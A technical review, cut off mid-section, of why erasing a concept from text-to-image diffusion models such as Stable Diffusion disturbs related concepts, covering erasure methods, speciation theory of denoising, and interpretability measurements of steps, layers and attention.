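# Entangled concepts in diffusion models: why erasing one concept disturbs its neighbours

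## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what erasing a concept changes

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, using the prompt to guide each step. Most researchers in this area study Stable Diffusion, which was released in 2022 with public code and weights. It was trained on a vast collection of captioned web images and can produce a wide range of content, including some that many people would rather it did not, such as nudity or close imitations of living artists. Concept erasure is the attempt to stop a trained model from producing a chosen concept, called the target, by changing either the model's weights or the way it generates images.

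Erasing one concept tends to disturb others. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) erased "horse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested the edited models with three kinds of prompt. Some named a horse, and some described a scene that usually contains one without using the word, such as a jockey at a racetrack. The rest named a close relative, such as a donkey. An image classifier then checked which animals appeared in the pictures. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a method from 2023, removed the horse from 80 percent of the pictures whose prompts named it, and prompts for seven related animals still worked 81 percent as often as before. But a third of the prompts that only implied a horse still produced one. STEREO, a 2025 method that trains the model to resist attempts to bring the erased concept back, removed the horse from every picture whose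 prompt named it and reduced that third to 7.5 percent, but prompts for the related animals worked only 15 percent as often as before.

The similarity between horses and donkeys may not explain all of that loss. In the same STEREO run, success on unrelated control concepts fell to 27 percent of its former level, so much of the damage was general. For the other four targets in the study's main comparison, success on the controls stayed between 64 and 96 percent of its former level.

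One explanation for the losses among neighbouring concepts is that no single part of the model holds "horse". Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) state this idea most fully in *GrOCE*, where they write that diffusion models spread a concept across the denoising trajectory, the attention maps and the cross-modal text embeddings simultaneously. Related concepts share this machinery, so an edit aimed at violence can also alter conflict and action. They make this claim in their introduction to motivate a new erasure method, and they give no measurements there to support it. The method deletes words close to the target from the prompt and re-encodes the rest before denoising begins. Because it acts only on the text, its success or failure cannot show whether the concept is also held in the attention maps and the denoising trajectory.

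*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey, reports that most erasure methods assume nearly the opposite, that concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, so a local edit can suppress one and spare the rest. "Deeply entangled" and "partly disentangled" could both be true of the same network. The important question is how much two concepts share, and where, and asking it precisely requires knowing what the model's parts are.

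### From noise to picture

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling real pictures. Take a picture x₀, pick a noise level t between 1 and T, and mix in random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t grows. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 levels, and at the last of them the original picture has a weight of less than one percent in the mix. The network receives the spoiled picture xₜ and the level t, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

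‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and θ stands for its weights.

A network that can estimate the noise in a picture can also remove some of it, and generation consists of doing this many times over. The loop begins with pure noise x_T. At each step the network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts a scaled portion of the prediction, and a little fresh noise goes back in:

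xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · fresh noise

Here αₜ is the value for step t, ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to t, and σₜ sets the size of the fresh noise, which is zero at the final step. The sequence from x_T to x₀ is called the denoising trajectory. Later samplers get from x_T to x₀ in far fewer steps; Wang and colleagues used 50.

The model uses the same weights at every noise level, with t as an extra input. Changing those weights therefore changes the whole trajectory, unless the method acts only at certain steps.

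Running diffusion on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space, and Stable Diffusion follows their design. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand. The encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers (the latent code), and the decoder turns such a grid back into a picture. Noising and denoising both happen on the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. The formulas stay the same, with xₜ now standing for a noisy latent code. The denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the grid at successively coarser resolutions and then returns step by step to the original resolution.

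### How the prompt steers the denoising

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters the loop through CLIP, a text encoder trained to match captions with images, which is why the literature calls its output cross-modal. CLIP turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. These vectors, called the text embedding, stay fixed for the whole trajectory.

The U-Net takes them in through cross-attention layers, which in Stable Diffusion sit at four resolutions, 64, 32, 16 and 8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. Each layer computes

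softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer computes the queries, Q, from the image by multiplying its current features, one vector per image region, by a learned matrix W_Q. It computes the keys, K, and the values, V, from the text by multiplying each word's vector by two more learned matrices, W_K and W_V. The product QKᵀ scores every region against every word, and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer gives each region the average of the value vectors under those weights. A word's weights, laid out over the image regions, form its cross-attention map. Each layer produces a new map for each word at each step, so generating one picture of a horse produces many maps for "horse".

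The model applies the same matrices W_K and W_V to every word, which is the simplest reason an edit for "horse" can also affect "donkey". If an edit adds a matrix ΔW to W_V, the value vector for any word with embedding c changes by ΔW·c. For "donkey", that change is zero only if its embedding has no component along the directions ΔW acts on, which is rarely true of a word whose embedding is similar to that of "horse".

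Cross-attention on its own follows prompts rather loosely, so nearly all systems add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they discard the prompt at random for a fraction of the examples, and the network ends up able to predict noise with a prompt c or without one. At generation time it does both, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

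ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, c) − w · ε_θ(xₜ)

This equals the promptless prediction plus (1 + w) times the difference the prompt makes. Many papers call 1 + w the guidance scale. Wang and colleagues set it to 7.5, a common choice, so w = 6.5. If an erasure slightly shifts the prompted prediction for "donkey" but leaves the promptless one unchanged, the shift is 7.5 times as large in the combined prediction at every step.

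Papers number the steps of generation in different directions. Ho and colleagues count down from T, at pure noise, to 0, at the clean picture. Ho and Salimans count up from step 1, at pure noise. Step 900 of 1,000 is therefore near the beginning of generation in the first paper and near the end in the second. The words "early" and "late" avoid confusion if they follow the order of generation, with early steps when noise is high and late steps when the picture is nearly clean. Wang and colleagues record activations at step 25 of 50, which is halfway by either count.

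### What an erasure method changes

Erasure should remove the target concept, even when a prompt only hints at it, and leave everything else unchanged. Experimenters cannot test everything else, so they test a sample, usually some neighbouring concepts and some unrelated controls. A good average over the controls can hide a bad result on a neighbouring concept. In every edited model that *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) examined, erasing "cup" reduced accuracy on "wine glass" from above 90 percent to below 50 percent.

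Xie and colleagues distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Wang and colleagues, however, use "concept unlearning" for what most others call erasure.

ESD is the usual reference point, and its training target shows how little an erasure method needs to specify. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, begin with a distribution. The new model should produce an image x with probability proportional to P(x)/P(c|x)^η, where P refers to the original model and c is the concept. Images that the original model associates strongly with the concept become rare, and η controls how rare. Bayes' rule and a gradient turn this into a rule about noise predictions:

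ε_new(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_old(xₜ, t) − η · [ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)]

The left side is the prediction of the copy being trained, given a partly denoised image xₜ and the prompt "horse". The arrow means that training pulls this prediction towards the right side, which is computed entirely from a frozen copy of the original model. The first term on the right, ε_old(xₜ, t), is the frozen model's prediction with no prompt. Used alone, it would train the copy to treat "horse" as an empty prompt. The bracket is the change that the word "horse" makes to the frozen model's prediction, which is the same quantity that guidance amplifies. The minus sign reverses this change, so the trained copy moves away from horses whenever it receives the word. Replacing 1 + w with −η in the guidance formula gives the same expression, so ESD trains the model's weights to reproduce guidance in reverse.

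The copy being trained generates its own training images, so the method needs no photographs of horses. At each update, the copy generates a partly denoised image from the prompt "horse", and the frozen model makes its two predictions for that image. Training then adjusts the copy's weights to bring its prediction closer to the target computed from those two. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates with one image each.

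A larger strength η removes more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. Erasing nudity with η = 1 removed 83 percent of the cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 percent. With η = 10, it removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent. The formula has no term for any concept other than the target, so any protection for neighbouring concepts comes from the choice of which weights to train and from stopping early. Many later methods add an explicit retain set for this reason.

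The effect of ESD depends a good deal on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the word being in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers of the U-Net, which contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt does not mention it. The ESD paper recommends ESD-x for artists' names and ESD-u for nudity and objects. In the horse experiment, Wang and colleagues report fine-tuning cross-attention layers in their ESD runs, with η = 5 and 200 updates. An edit tied so closely to the word "horse" could be expected to let horses appear when the prompt mentions a jockey instead, and some of the contrast with STEREO may come from this choice of layers.

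ESD and STEREO are fine-tuning methods, which change weights by gradual training. Closed-form methods compute new cross-attention weights in a single calculation. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, UCE. It solves a least-squares problem for new matrices W_K and W_V that map the target's embedding to the output of an anchor concept (say "art" for a painter's name) while changing the outputs for a list of preserved concepts as little as possible. The list addresses a known weakness of TIME, an earlier method in which editing a model to depict doctors as female might also make it depict teachers as female.

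The third family of methods intervenes during sampling and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a guidance term that pushes each step away from the target concept. Other methods edit the text embedding or switch off selected features inside the network. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that anyone who has a copy of the model can remove such an add-on.

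### Which models the evidence comes from

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022. Researchers have kept using it partly so that they can compare new methods with old ones, but it is no longer typical. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) is a moderate step away from it, with a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder. It kept cross-attention, so it at least has the kind of maps that findings about cross-attention describe.

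That is less clear in FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter model that replaces the U-Net with a transformer. The transformer treats the picture as a sequence of patches and processes text and patches together in joint attention. Words and patches all supply queries, keys and values, so they influence each other, and the representation of "horse" changes from layer to layer. In Stable Diffusion, the text embedding stays fixed while the image features change. A researcher can still extract the text-to-image portion of FLUX's attention weights, but it is not equivalent to a cross-attention map because each patch divides its attention among words and other patches. Wang and colleagues found no layer in FLUX that corresponds to the one they measured in Stable Diffusion.

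FLUX also handles text differently. It takes its word-by-word features from T5, an encoder trained only on text, so Han and colleagues' term "cross-modal embeddings" fits CLIP much better than T5. Kumar and colleagues point out that in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the conditioning signal has to pass through a narrow projection layer between the text encoder and the image network. They replace this layer with one that lets them switch off features tied to the target. This gives an erasure method a single place to act, even if the concept spreads out again after that layer.

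## Mathematical models: when related concepts separate during denoising

Denoising starts from pure noise, which is no more like a horse than a castle, and ends with a picture that clearly shows one or the other. Somewhere in between, the trajectory reaches a point after which almost every way of continuing it would end in the same class. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call this speciation, by analogy with evolution, and derive a formula for when it happens.

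The formula gives different separation times for different pairs of classes. If horses separate from castles early in generation but from donkeys only late, then for part of the trajectory the same noisy images can lead to either a horse or a donkey. That would make precise one part of Han and colleagues' claim, that related concepts share the denoising trajectory.

### When two classes separate

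The theory measures noise with a continuous clock t. Setting √ᾱₜ = e^(−t) in the formula for spoiling a picture gives

xₜ = e^(−t) · x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · ε

The picture is clean at t = 0, and large t belongs to the early steps of generation.

Now take pictures from two very different classes and find the direction along which they vary most. This will mostly be the direction that leads from one class to the other. Let Λ be the variance of the pictures along it. Multiplying every picture by e^(−t) multiplies that variance by e^(−2t), and the noise adds a variance of 1 − e^(−2t) in every direction. The total at time t is

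Λe^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−2t))

As long as Λe^(−2t) is much larger than the noise variance, a noisy picture still reveals its class. Once the two are of similar size, the noise hides the difference. If Λ is large, e^(−2t) is tiny by then and the noise variance is close to 1, which gives the criterion of Biroli and colleagues:

Λe^(−2t) = 1, or t = ½ ln Λ

This argument describes images as they become noisier. Generation passes through the same distributions in reverse, so the trajectories of the two classes separate at about the same t.

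Suppose that Λ is 100 for horses and castles and 4 for horses and donkeys. (Two equally common classes whose centres lie a distance D apart contribute a variance of D²/4, so the centres would be 20 and 4 units apart.) Horses and castles separate near t = ½ ln 100, or about 2.3, and horses and donkeys near t = ½ ln 4, or about 0.7. Generation reaches 2.3 first, and from there until about 0.7, a noisy image is no longer likely to become a castle but can still become a horse or a donkey. If the noisy image were the network's only input, an edit that changed the network's response to it would affect both animals.

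These values of Λ are illustrative, and the criterion is asymptotic, because the split becomes sharp only as Λ grows without limit. Biroli and colleagues also note that the 1 on the right-hand side is a convention and that another number of similar size would work. Treating the noise variance as 1 has almost no effect when Λ = 100, but it is a rougher approximation when Λ = 4, where the noise variance at t = 0.69 is actually 0.75. Setting the two variances exactly equal in that case moves the split to t = 0.80.

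Λ is also a poor measure of how different two concepts are in meaning. For pandas and seashores, one of the pairs that Biroli and colleagues studied, Λ was 3.05 and the predicted split time was 0.56 at 16 by 16 pixels. At 32 by 32 pixels, which is four times as many, Λ was 12.11 and the predicted split time was 1.25 for the same two concepts. Split times for different pairs are therefore comparable only at the same resolution and scaling.

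To test the prediction, Biroli and colleagues trained models that take no prompts on five image sets, each with two classes. They stopped generation at time t, made two copies of the noisy image and let each continue with its own random noise. A classifier then checked whether the two finished images belonged to the same class. They did half the time at large t, as expected by chance, and almost always at small t. The formula uses a single number from the data, and its predicted split times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05. When the researchers divided t by the predicted time for each set, the five curves of agreement against time looked much alike, which supports the formula.

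### How noise hides a difference

A split time is a convenient summary of a gradual change. For example, take two classes that are Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and centres at −1 and +1. The best classifier labels each sample by its sign and misclassifies 15.9 percent of clean samples. Adding noise leaves the variance of each class at 1, because e^(−2t) · 1 + (1 − e^(−2t)) = 1, but moves the centres to −e^(−t) and +e^(−t). When e^(−t), the remaining fraction of the signal, is 0.5, the best classifier's error rate is 30.9 percent. At 0.1 it is 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

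With a variance of 1 for each class and the same distances of 20 and 4 units, the best classifier at t = 1.5, between the two splits, confuses a horse with a castle 1.3 percent of the time and a horse with a donkey 32.8 percent of the time. At each pair's own split time, the centres are exactly two units apart, so the error is 15.9 percent.

These error rates for classifying noisy images also determine which classes denoising can still reach. Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, proves that the chance of a noisy image ending in a class equals the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to that class given the image. If a noisy image is 60 percent likely to have come from a horse, then 60 percent of its continuations end as horses. The proof assumes perfect noise predictions and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Under the same assumptions,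 once a class has reached a probability of 95 percent, it has at least a 90 percent chance of remaining the most probable class for the rest of the trajectory. Bozorgnia notes that when the number of dimensions is fixed, as in any real model, the transition is smooth and different ways of measuring it can place it at different noise levels.

### Many classes, and clusters within clusters

Biroli and colleagues assumed two classes and one dominant direction, so applying their formula to one pair of classes at a time needs a further argument. Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues (2026) provide that argument in *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure*. In their criterion, two classes merge under noise when the average evidence for the correct class is no larger than its random fluctuations. The comparison involves only those two classes, however many others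 the data contain. For classes with different averages, the criterion recovers the earlier formula, ½ ln Λ, up to a constant that depends on how much confusion between the classes one tolerates.

They illustrate the idea with photographs of cats, dogs, eagles and seagulls. During one stretch of generation, the best guess about the final picture may still switch between cat and dog but no longer to a bird. They tested the theory on artificial chains of 1,600 two-valued units, for which its predictions can be calculated. Adjacent units tend to agree, and the three classes differed only in the strength of that tendency (0.2, 0.3 or 1.0). The theory predicted that noise would merge the two similar classes at t ≈ 0.42 and the distant one with them at t ≈ 1.39. The researchers added noise to samples up to a chosen t, denoised them again and recorded which class came out. As t increased, samples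 first switched between the two similar classes, then among all three after the second predicted time.

All three classes in that test had the same average. Achilli and colleagues show that, in N dimensions, such classes separate near ¼ ln N, whereas classes with different averages separate near ½ ln N. Concepts that differ in texture or arrangement rather than average appearance should therefore separate later in generation.

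Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, took 1,000 images per class from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey photographs of clothing, and reduced each image to 30 numbers. They lowered the noise until the distribution of noisy images first developed a second peak. This happened at a noise variance of 20.5 for trousers and sneakers and 6.8 for pullovers and coats, measured relative to the unshrunken pictures. On the time scale used above, those are about t = 1.5 and t = 1.0, so the less similar pair did split earlier in generation.

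When the close pair split, however, both new peaks were mixtures of pullovers and coats, one with 60 percent coats and the other with 40 percent. The direction of the split was nearly at right angles to the line between the average pullover and the average coat. At that noise level, variation among the coats was larger than the difference between the two classes. The worked example assumes that "horse or donkey" is settled right after "not a castle", but the animal's pose or the colour of the background might just as well be settled before the species.

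Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, study a procedure that adds noise to a sample of one class for a time t, then denoises it with the model for all the data. They prove limits on t within which the result looks like a random draw from a larger group, such as "horse or donkey". The noise must run long enough to blur the differences within the group, but stop before the group blurs into everything else. The lower limit grows with the logarithm of the largest distance inside the group, and the upper limit with the logarithm of the smallest distance from the group to the rest. If the lower limit is below the upper one, the interval between them is a critical window. By chaining such windows, Li and Chen show that generation from a model of suitably nested clusters proceeds through a series of choices, from coarse groups to fine ones.

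Their example has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with variance 1. With a little noise added, a sample from the cluster at −14,900 returns to that cluster when denoised. With more noise, it ends up in either of the two negative clusters, and with even more, in any of the four. For an error tolerance of 0.1, the formulas guarantee that it ends up in one of the two negative clusters if denoising starts between about t = 7.6 and t = 8.2.

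Such clusters are much further apart than anything in the horse example, and the guarantee depends on that separation. With distances of 4 and 20 units and the same tolerance, the lower limit is about 3.7 and the upper limit is below 2, so there is no guaranteed window. The intermediate state may still exist, since these conditions are only sufficient, but for concepts at ordinary distances, support for it comes from the asymptotic formula and experiments.

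Classes in natural images probably do not form a few well-separated clusters. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which the data form clusters within clusters at every scale. Speciation then happens over a range of noise levels, as the trajectory settles into successively finer branches. The boundaries that form early in generation are also the sharpest relative to the regions they divide. If concepts are organised this way, the boundary between horse and donkey forms later than the one between animal and building, and is more blurred.

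### Classes that share parts

Modelling concepts as clusters of points leaves out the parts they share, such as the legs and hooves of a horse and a donkey. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) studies data in which classes reuse the same parts. In its random hierarchy model, a class label produces a short string of high-level features, each of which produces a string of lower-level features, and so on down to symbols that stand for pixels. Each feature can produce any of m equivalent strings, and no two features can produce the same string. The main runs used 32 possible symbols, m = 8, strings of length two and ten levels, which gives 1,024 symbols per sample.

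Because the data form a tree, an exact algorithm can calculate how likely each feature is to survive noising and denoising. A simpler approximation shows why the class behaves differently from the details. If p is the belief in the correct symbol at one level, the belief one level up is

p′ = [pˢ + f · (m − 1)/(mv − 1) · (1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f · (1 − pˢ)]

where v is the number of symbols, s is the length of a string and f = m/v^(s−1). In the main runs f is 0.25, and the formula has a tipping point at about p = 0.29. If the noise leaves a belief of 0.4 in each bottom symbol, ten applications of the formula raise it to 0.99 for the class. A belief of 0.2 falls to 0.03, which is what guessing among 32 classes would give. A small increase in noise can therefore wipe out the class, while the individual symbols at the bottom fade smoothly. The tipping point exists only when s · f is below 1, so that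 the rules exclude enough strings for intact symbols to correct damaged ones.

Sclocchi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The model generated images of 256 by 256 pixels without prompts or class labels. They took 10,000 photographs, ten per class, added noise up to a chosen step out of 1,000 and let the model denoise them. They then passed each original and its denoised version through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and measured how similar the activations were at every layer. Similarity in the classifier's output, which reflects the class, dropped sharply around step 500, while similarity in its first layers, which respond to local detail, declined gradually. After the drop, similarity was higher in the first layers than in the output.

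In one series of pictures, a leopard turns into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and after more noise into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. Ho and colleagues concluded from their own pictures that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features, but Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree. Their evidence is stronger, because it rests on thousands of photographs and they found the same pattern with a different family of classifiers. It does not show whether the class tends to change to a close relative first, because the similarity curves measure how far the class has moved without sorting the new classes by their relation to the old one.

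In the hierarchical model, related concepts can share features even late in denoising, after their classes have separated. At early steps, the class is undecided, so the same noisy image could become a horse or a donkey. At late steps, the class is fixed, but the diffusion model is generating details such as hooves and fur that could belong to either animal. Erasing "horse" by editing only the late steps could therefore still damage "donkey" if the edit changed how the model generates those details.

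### What changes when there is a prompt

A text-to-image model receives the prompt from the first denoising step, so it can respond differently to the same noisy image depending on whether the prompt names a horse or a donkey. Even when the two concepts share a noisy image, erasing one therefore damages the other only if the network's responses to the two words also overlap. The theory of speciation does not account for this overlap in responses.

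It does suggest that the overlap would matter most at early steps. At that stage, the partly denoised horses on which ESD trains look almost the same as partly denoised donkeys, so the network has little besides the prompt to distinguish when the edit should apply. At late steps, it can also use the image to distinguish the two cases.

Two studies test when features are settled in prompted models. Li and Chen generated 250 pictures of cars with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from a single prompt, added noise to them, denoised them again and labelled the results with CLIP. Agreement with the original background fell by 25 percent between noise steps 480 and 490 out of 500, whereas agreement on colour fell mainly between steps 450 and 470. The model therefore seems to settle the background before the colour. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender fell from over 80 percent to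 roughly 50 percent within four steps. The prompt left gender open, so the model had to settle it during denoising, much as an unprompted model settles the class.

Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, studied a case closer to concept erasure, because their prompts name the feature. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added blue walls, a black-and-white style, a window or a cat. At each noise level, they used the model's noise predictions to estimate the remaining uncertainty about which of two prompts a noisy image belonged to. This uncertainty disappeared early for the walls and the black-and-white style and lasted longer for the window and the cat. The estimates depend on how well calibrated the noise predictions are, and the researchers caution that a small change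 to the prompt can alter more of the picture than intended. Neither study compared a concept with a close relative, so the horse-and-donkey prediction remains untested in a prompted model. Researchers can also study the question inside the network by measuring activations and attention maps at different steps.

None of this work erased a concept, but Causin and Marta study errors in the noise prediction, which are the closest thing to an edit. To a first approximation, only the component of an error along the direction in which the peaks separate moves the split. For trousers and sneakers, an error of 1 percent along that direction can change the noise variance at the split by up to 10 percent, while an error of the same size in other directions has almost no effect. Two small networks with overall errors of 4 to 5 percent never separated the two classes. An erasure method deliberately changes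 the noise prediction along directions that distinguish the target, so a small edit could in principle shift or remove the split between the target and related concepts. Experiments that erase at chosen steps could test whether this happens in practice.

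## Measurements inside unedited models: steps, layers and attention maps

Researchers can read a model's internal activations during generation and check whether they predict the finished picture, which establishes a correlation. They can also change the activations and see whether the picture changes, which is evidence of a cause. The two methods can give different results. Late in generation, researchers can predict a horse's position very accurately from the activations, but changing them no longer moves the horse.

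### Reading the denoising steps

At one position in the image grid, a typical activation in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a list of 1,280 numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Its encoder computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

where x is the activation and b is a learned offset. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

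x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training reduces the difference between x and x̂. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, usually called a feature, and z contains the strength of each feature. If one feature responded to hooves, both horses and donkeys would activate it, and z would show the overlap between the two concepts.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used this tool to study how a picture takes shape. They collected activations from 200,000 prompts at the first, middle and last denoising steps. The activations came from the cross-attention block at the bottleneck, where the U-Net's image grid is smallest, and from the nearest cross-attention block on each side. They trained a separate 5,120-feature autoencoder for each combination of step and block.

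To find out what the features respond to, they generated pictures from 40,000 other prompts and had vision models outline and name the objects. A feature received an object's name if its active region and the object's outline had an overlap above 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

They then tried to predict the layout of pictures generated from 5,000 new prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the grid positions whose active features had labels close in meaning to that noun, and compared the marked region with the object in the finished picture. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, the bottleneck features gave an average overlap of about 0.26. The scores then rose and levelled off by the middle step.

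An overlap of 0.26 is modest. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) got about 0.20 on a different set of generated images by scoring a mask that covers the whole picture. Pure noise can still hold some information about the layout because Tinaz and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that normally adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the finished picture. The experiments on split times, by contrast, measured what fresh noise could still change.

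The study also roughly measures how mixed the features are. From the first step to the last, the average similarity between different features' labels fell from 0.433 to 0.344, and the objects listed under a single feature became more alike. This fits the theory that concepts separate gradually. However, the measure compares the meanings of the labels, not the activations, and the labels come from matching features to the finished picture. That match is poorest at the first step, so wrong labels could make early features look mixed even if they were not.

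Because each step has its own autoencoder, Tinaz and colleagues could not follow one feature across steps. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single set of 10,240 features for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. They found that activity related to a concept moves from the earliest of the four blocks towards the later ones as denoising proceeds. They also report that semantically related concepts share features, which is close to a direct observation of entanglement. Their training encourages the four blocks to use similar features, but it has no term that pulls related concepts together, so it did not build in the sharing between concepts.

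The features picked out for a concept vary somewhat with the random seed, however. When Lei and Yao listed the ten features most specific to a concept using different seeds, the lists had about seven features in common.

Sparse autoencoders also miss much of the variance in a model's activations. With 20 active features, those of Tinaz and colleagues captured 45 to 65 percent of the variance in activations produced with a prompt, and SharedSAE captured about 60 percent. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that training to reconstruct activations determines which features an autoencoder learns. These features may not be the ones the image model uses, and two concepts that share none of them could still overlap in the part of the activations that the autoencoder misses.

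Early activations are informative in newer models too. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained small networks to predict, after 20 percent of the steps, how eight automatic evaluators would score the finished picture. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the rank correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. Some of that correlation could arise because some prompts are easier than others. But the activations also carry information about the individual picture. In Stable Diffusion 2, choosing the most promising of five candidates for the same prompt raised the average score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.49 to 1.59. However, quality is a much cruder property than which animal appears, and the study only read the activations without changing them.

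### Changing the picture early, midway and late

Tinaz and colleagues also used their features to intervene, in one test trying to force an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the object's features to the activations in that quarter, subtracted them everywhere else, and left the rest of the model unchanged. A segmentation model then located the object in the resulting image. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a cat and a bird.

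The early interventions covered the first 40 percent of the trajectory and put the object in the intended quarter 80 percent of the time. Midway interventions, over the next 40 percent, succeeded 35 percent of the time, and late ones succeeded 23 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 25 percent. In one midway attempt to move a book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a second book. The location of the main objects was fixed by then, but the object in a given place could apparently still change.

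The stages are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the late stage. A stronger edit in the middle stage might have moved more objects, although the one used already distorted the pictures. Some of the signal also bypasses any edit at the bottleneck, because a U-Net's skip connections carry information directly from its early layers to its late ones. Tinaz and colleagues suggest this is why the early-stage edits had to be so strong.

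A second test added a style or setting, such as "cartoon" or "painting", to the whole picture. The researchers counted an edit as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the target. Of the early edits, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 93 percent of midway edits and 78 percent of late edits. (These figures come from the paper's table; its prose swaps the early and late ones.) Any increase counted, however small, so an edit with random effects would succeed about half the time. The average gain in similarity was 0.021 midway and no more than 0.007 at the other two stages. Early edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and late edits changed little beyond texture.

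Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, changed the prompt during generation rather than editing the activations. They began with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched partway to one that added a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a vision-language model to check whether the finished picture showed the added concept. Repeating this with the switch at different steps shows how late a concept can still enter the picture. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

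Weather, season, time of day and style had to be added early, while age and gender could be added until around the middle. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added especially early. The same concept could sometimes be added late to an outdoor scene but only early to an indoor one. There is therefore probably no single step at which "horse" becomes fixed.

Sammani and colleagues found that style has to enter early, while Tinaz and colleagues found that midway edits change it best. These findings may seem to conflict because the interventions differ. Sammani and colleagues switched the prompt, which affects every remaining step, so an early switch also covers the middle steps, and a late switch may fail because few steps are left. Tinaz and colleagues confined each edit to one stage and changed a feature directly, possibly much more strongly than a few added words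 would.

Sammani and colleagues' main test adds a concept to a neutral prompt. They also tried the reverse, which is closer to erasure, by starting with the concept in the prompt and removing it partway through generation. They did not make this their main measure because confounding factors made the results less stable and harder to interpret. Switching the prompt from "horse" to "donkey" at different steps would test more directly how long two related concepts can follow the same trajectory.

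### Which layers can bring a concept back

Causal tracing is an intervention that tests one layer at a time. Researchers first generate a picture from an intact prompt, such as "a photo of a dog in a forest", and store every layer's activations. They then add random noise to the embedding of "dog" so that the picture no longer follows the prompt. They repeat this corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activations with the stored ones at every denoising step. If the dog reappears, they call that layer causal. The procedure is also called activation patching, as in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026).

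Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They tested 70 layers of the U-Net for four kinds of content: objects, style, colour and action. They used CLIP to score how well each restored picture matched the original caption, and used human ratings on a small set of prompts to decide what score counted as a recovery.

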